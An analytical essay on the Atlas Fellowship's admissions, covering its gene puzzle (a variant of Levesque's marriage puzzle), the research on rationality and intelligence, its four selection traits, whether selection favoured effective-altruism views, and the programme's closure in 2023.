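Atlas invited students on its website to start their application by solving a puzzle. In the puzzle, Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius do not, and whether Carmen has it is unknown. The question is whether anyone who has the gene is analysing the genes of someone who doesn't.

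Lumiere Education gives the possible answers as "Yes", "No" and "Can't say", and lists the puzzle as a Stage 1 question from "last year's application" without naming the year. The puzzle is also undated on the surviving copy of Atlas's website, which mixes text from 2022 and 2023, so Atlas may have used it in one round or both.

"Can't say" is tempting because Carmen's genes are unknown, but there are only two possibilities:

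- If Carmen has the gene, she is analysing Darius, who doesn't.
- If Carmen does not have the gene, Brett, who does, is analysing her.

The answer is "Yes" in both cases, even though we never learn which person makes it true. Somewhere between Brett and Darius, the chain has to pass from a person with the gene to a person without it. Aisha is a distraction because she lacks the gene, so she can't be the person the question asks about.

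The puzzle is a reworded version of a well-known one about marriage. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The psychologist Keith Stanovich discussed the marriage version in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* in 2009 and credited it to Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. More than 80% of people wrongly say the answer cannot be determined. In an earlier study of Canadian university students, Stanovich and Maggie Toplak found that 13% got it right.

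Atlas's version is slightly less ambiguous than the original marriage puzzle. Some people who got the original wrong wondered afterwards whether a widowed or divorced person counts as unmarried, but a person either has gene A or does not.

### What the puzzle can measure

Stanovich used the puzzle to show that people tend to avoid mental effort. Most can work through the cases when told to, or when "cannot be determined" is not among the answers, but few do so unprompted. Atlas's question is therefore difficult because it includes the option "Can't say". With only "Yes" and "No" as options, it would have tested little except reading and simple logic.

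He also argued that this habit is largely separate from intelligence, and put the correlation between IQ and avoiding such mental shortcuts at 0.20 to 0.30. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives a similar range, about 0.20 to 0.35, for several kinds of reasoning task, including this one. It adds that even after correction for range restriction, the correlations allow large differences between intelligence and rationality.

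Burgoyne et al. (2021) later found a closer connection in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They gave 331 people a set of rationality tests and a set of intelligence tests, then estimated the ability underlying each set, which removes much of the noise in individual tests. The two abilities correlated at 0.54. A single puzzle may therefore be a weak measure of intelligence, but a Stage 1 made up of many such puzzles would have worked partly as an intelligence test. This would have suited Atlas, which said it wanted both qualities.

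A single puzzle would also have been a poor filter. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave the marriage version to students and staff at a selective Australian university. Only 19% of first-years with weak school mathematics solved it, compared with 29% of first-years with a strong mathematics background, 48% of second-years on the advanced course and 53% of research academics in the mathematical sciences.

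The strong first-years, who were 18 or 19 on average, are probably the closest match to Atlas's applicants. Rejecting everyone who missed this question would have excluded 71% of these students and nearly half of the professional mathematicians. Atlas presumably used a total score instead, but it did not publish the number of Stage 1 questions or a pass mark.

The conditions also differed. Cresswell and Speelman supervised their participants, while Atlas's applicants filled in an online form and could take their time, ask a friend or search for the answer. The puzzle may have done more to attract students who enjoy this kind of problem than to separate strong applicants from weak ones.

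### Aliens, food and music

By contrast, the Stage 2 example in the part of the website dated 2023 asked applicants whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy eating human food or listening to human music.

This question has no agreed answer. An applicant might start by noting that food has to suit an alien's chemistry and could easily poison it, while music needs only some way of sensing vibrations. But an animal that can hear music may not enjoy it. Any living thing has to take in energy, so liking some kinds of food may be more common in the universe than liking any patterns of sound. In a good answer, the applicant would identify which of these assumptions matters most and say how confident they are in it.

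A computer can mark the gene puzzle, but a person has to read the answers about aliens, and two readers may disagree about which is best. But the aliens question shows how someone reasons when nobody can look up the answer. It also seems fairer than the 2022 reading on AI risk, since few teenagers have practised for it. Atlas told students that if they enjoyed thinking about the application questions, they would probably enjoy the summer programme, so Stage 2 also helped them decide whether they wanted to go.

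Lumiere Education advised applicants in the preliminary stage to interpret vague questions in ways nobody would expect. This might help with the question about aliens, but it would be bad advice for the gene puzzle, which has one right answer.

### The four traits

Atlas published four traits it looked for. It thought a promising applicant would probably have at least three, but called the traits "merely guidelines" and expected many exceptions. Students determined to develop the traits could also be a good fit.

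The first criterion was intellectual ability. The indicators Atlas listed were passion projects, original research, success in competitions such as debating or coding, olympiad medals in science and mathematics, and high exam scores. The suggested scores were at least 1420 on the PSAT, 1500 on the SAT or 34 on the ACT. Atlas said that students from nontraditional backgrounds who had none of these could "just try the problems" and would do well on the application if they could solve them.

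The invitation is believable because both written stages could test this trait directly, so a student without medals could show the same ability by solving the problems. It is less clear whether medals and scores gave other applicants an extra advantage. Atlas must have collected test scores in 2022, because someone counted the applicants with outstanding ones, but it did not say how much weight they carried. Lumiere Education's first tip was to focus on test scores, which was a natural reading of a page with exact thresholds, though probably not the message Atlas intended.

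Agency, the second trait, meant inventing and pursuing one's own solutions without being told to. A set problem is a poor test of this because the applicant doesn't choose what to work on. Past projects would be the best evidence. A form can list them, but a parent or teacher may have done much of the work, so the best place to check was Stage 3, where an interviewer could ask why the student had started a project, what went wrong and what they did next.

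The third criterion was "an affinity for truth", which Atlas described as seeking out challenges to one's opinions and eagerly changing one's mind in response to evidence. An interviewer can test this by giving the applicant a new fact and seeing how they respond, but applicants who had read the website knew that Atlas liked people who changed their minds, and could just agree. This trait would have been harder to fake if interviewers had sometimes offered a bad counterargument, which the applicant should resist.

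The last criterion was intellectual curiosity. Atlas's examples included a deep knowledge of plants or of the customs of medieval Chinese peasants, and wondering why plants are green instead of red or black. An interviewer would quickly learn whether someone's knowledge was deep by asking a few follow-up questions. Written answers could also show this if applicants had some freedom to choose their subject.

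In principle, a student with agency, curiosity and an affinity for truth could be promising despite having less intellectual ability. But if Stage 1 consisted mainly of puzzles, that student would probably have been eliminated before anyone asked about their projects. Intellectual ability would then have been a requirement in practice, and the selectors would have used the other three traits to choose among the remaining students.

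The undated list apparently meant for nominators repeats some of these traits and adds others, including careful thinking about one's values and an interest in rationality and cognition. The entry "Takes ideas seriously" still has a placeholder instead of an explanation, so Atlas may never have finished or used the list.

### Did Atlas select for value alignment?

In the April announcement, Vollmer wrote that admissions selected for "rationality, intelligence, and agency (rather than things like value alignment)". Value alignment here means agreement with the aims of effective altruism. He said the programme aimed to develop participants' intellectual and entrepreneurial abilities rather than change their career plans, and that instructors would help participants clarify their own values without trying to change those values.

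The published criteria support him. None of the four traits mentions altruism, catastrophic risks or a willingness to work on them. An applicant's values would not affect their answer to the gene puzzle and would have very little effect on their answer to the question about aliens. Even the AI-risk essay in 2022 required analysis, and a sceptic could do well on it.

The funder's aims were different. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2 million for Atlas, dated 2023 in its list of *Atlas Fellowship* grants. It wrote that Atlas's activities were "all aimed at helping talented high school students pursue impactful careers", and filed the grant under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, listed the same grant under growing and empowering "the EA community".

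These aims are consistent with Vollmer's statement about admissions. A funder that wants more people to work on catastrophic risks can reasonably pay to gather very able teenagers and introduce them to the subject, in the hope that some become interested. The 2023 programme focused especially on artificial intelligence and offered an elective on the risks from highly advanced AI. But the aims are harder to reconcile with what he said about the programme. Open Philanthropy was paying for impactful careers, so it would be odd if it did not care whether fellows changed their plans.

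Selection can also favour a community even when applicants are not asked about their values. Vollmer posted his announcement on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so people who already liked these ideas were more likely to see it. The gene puzzle may have given them a further advantage. In a survey of LessWrong users, 46% answered the marriage version correctly, compared with 13% of the Canadian students. The figure was 58% among the third of users most involved with the site and 31% among the least involved third. Most of this gap remained after the survey's analyst controlled for intelligence.

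Some of these users had probably seen the puzzle before, as one of them pointed out, and people who like such puzzles may be drawn to LessWrong. Either way, a test of "rationality" that includes this puzzle will tend to favour LessWrong readers, many of whom, though by no means all, are sympathetic to effective altruism.

Vollmer's statement is therefore believable as an account of what the selectors tried to reward, but it does not show whether the fellows agreed with EA more than other able teenagers did. Atlas could have found out by asking all applicants about their views on a form hidden from the selectors, then comparing the answers of those who progressed with the answers of those who did not. It published nothing of this kind.

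### The missing figures for 2023

Atlas did not publish the number of applicants in 2023, and Lumiere Education gives no separate count for the second round. The number of fellows selected in 2023 is also unknown, because the website gives only the 2022 figure of 111.

This is a pity, because the smaller scholarship came close to testing the main question in the February debate. The critic had guessed that half the original award would attract most of the same applicants, and Atlas then offered only a fifth of the original award, $10,000. If the number of applicants with outstanding test scores had not fallen, the critic's case would have looked much stronger.

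It would have been an imperfect experiment because more people had heard of Atlas by its second year, which could have hidden a fall in interest caused by the smaller award. Atlas could have partly corrected for this by asking students who turned down a place whether the money was the reason.

### The closure

In November 2023 Vollmer wrote to fellows, parents and supporters that Atlas would not run any more programmes. The EA Forum's topic page on the *Atlas Fellowship* also records the closure and cites the letter by its title. Vollmer gave three reasons:

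- He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but the funding landscape for programmes like Atlas had changed and was unlikely to support this.
- The programme had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped".
- AI was advancing rapidly, and he and other staff thought they would have more impact by working to make advanced AI safe.

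The first reason concerns expansion. Vollmer did not say that Atlas had run out of money for a programme of its existing size, or connect the change in funding with the smaller scholarship. The third reason concerns what else the staff could do with their time, and could have led them to close even a successful programme.

The second is the most relevant to admissions, but it has several possible explanations. Atlas may have chosen the wrong students, or it may have chosen well but had little effect on them in 11 days. It may also have picked students who would have pursued ambitious projects anyway, or Vollmer's original hopes may have been too high. He wrote that the decision to close followed a thorough evaluation of the programme's impact, but Atlas did not publish it. Students who had hoped to apply in 2024 received a list of other opportunities, books and resources instead.
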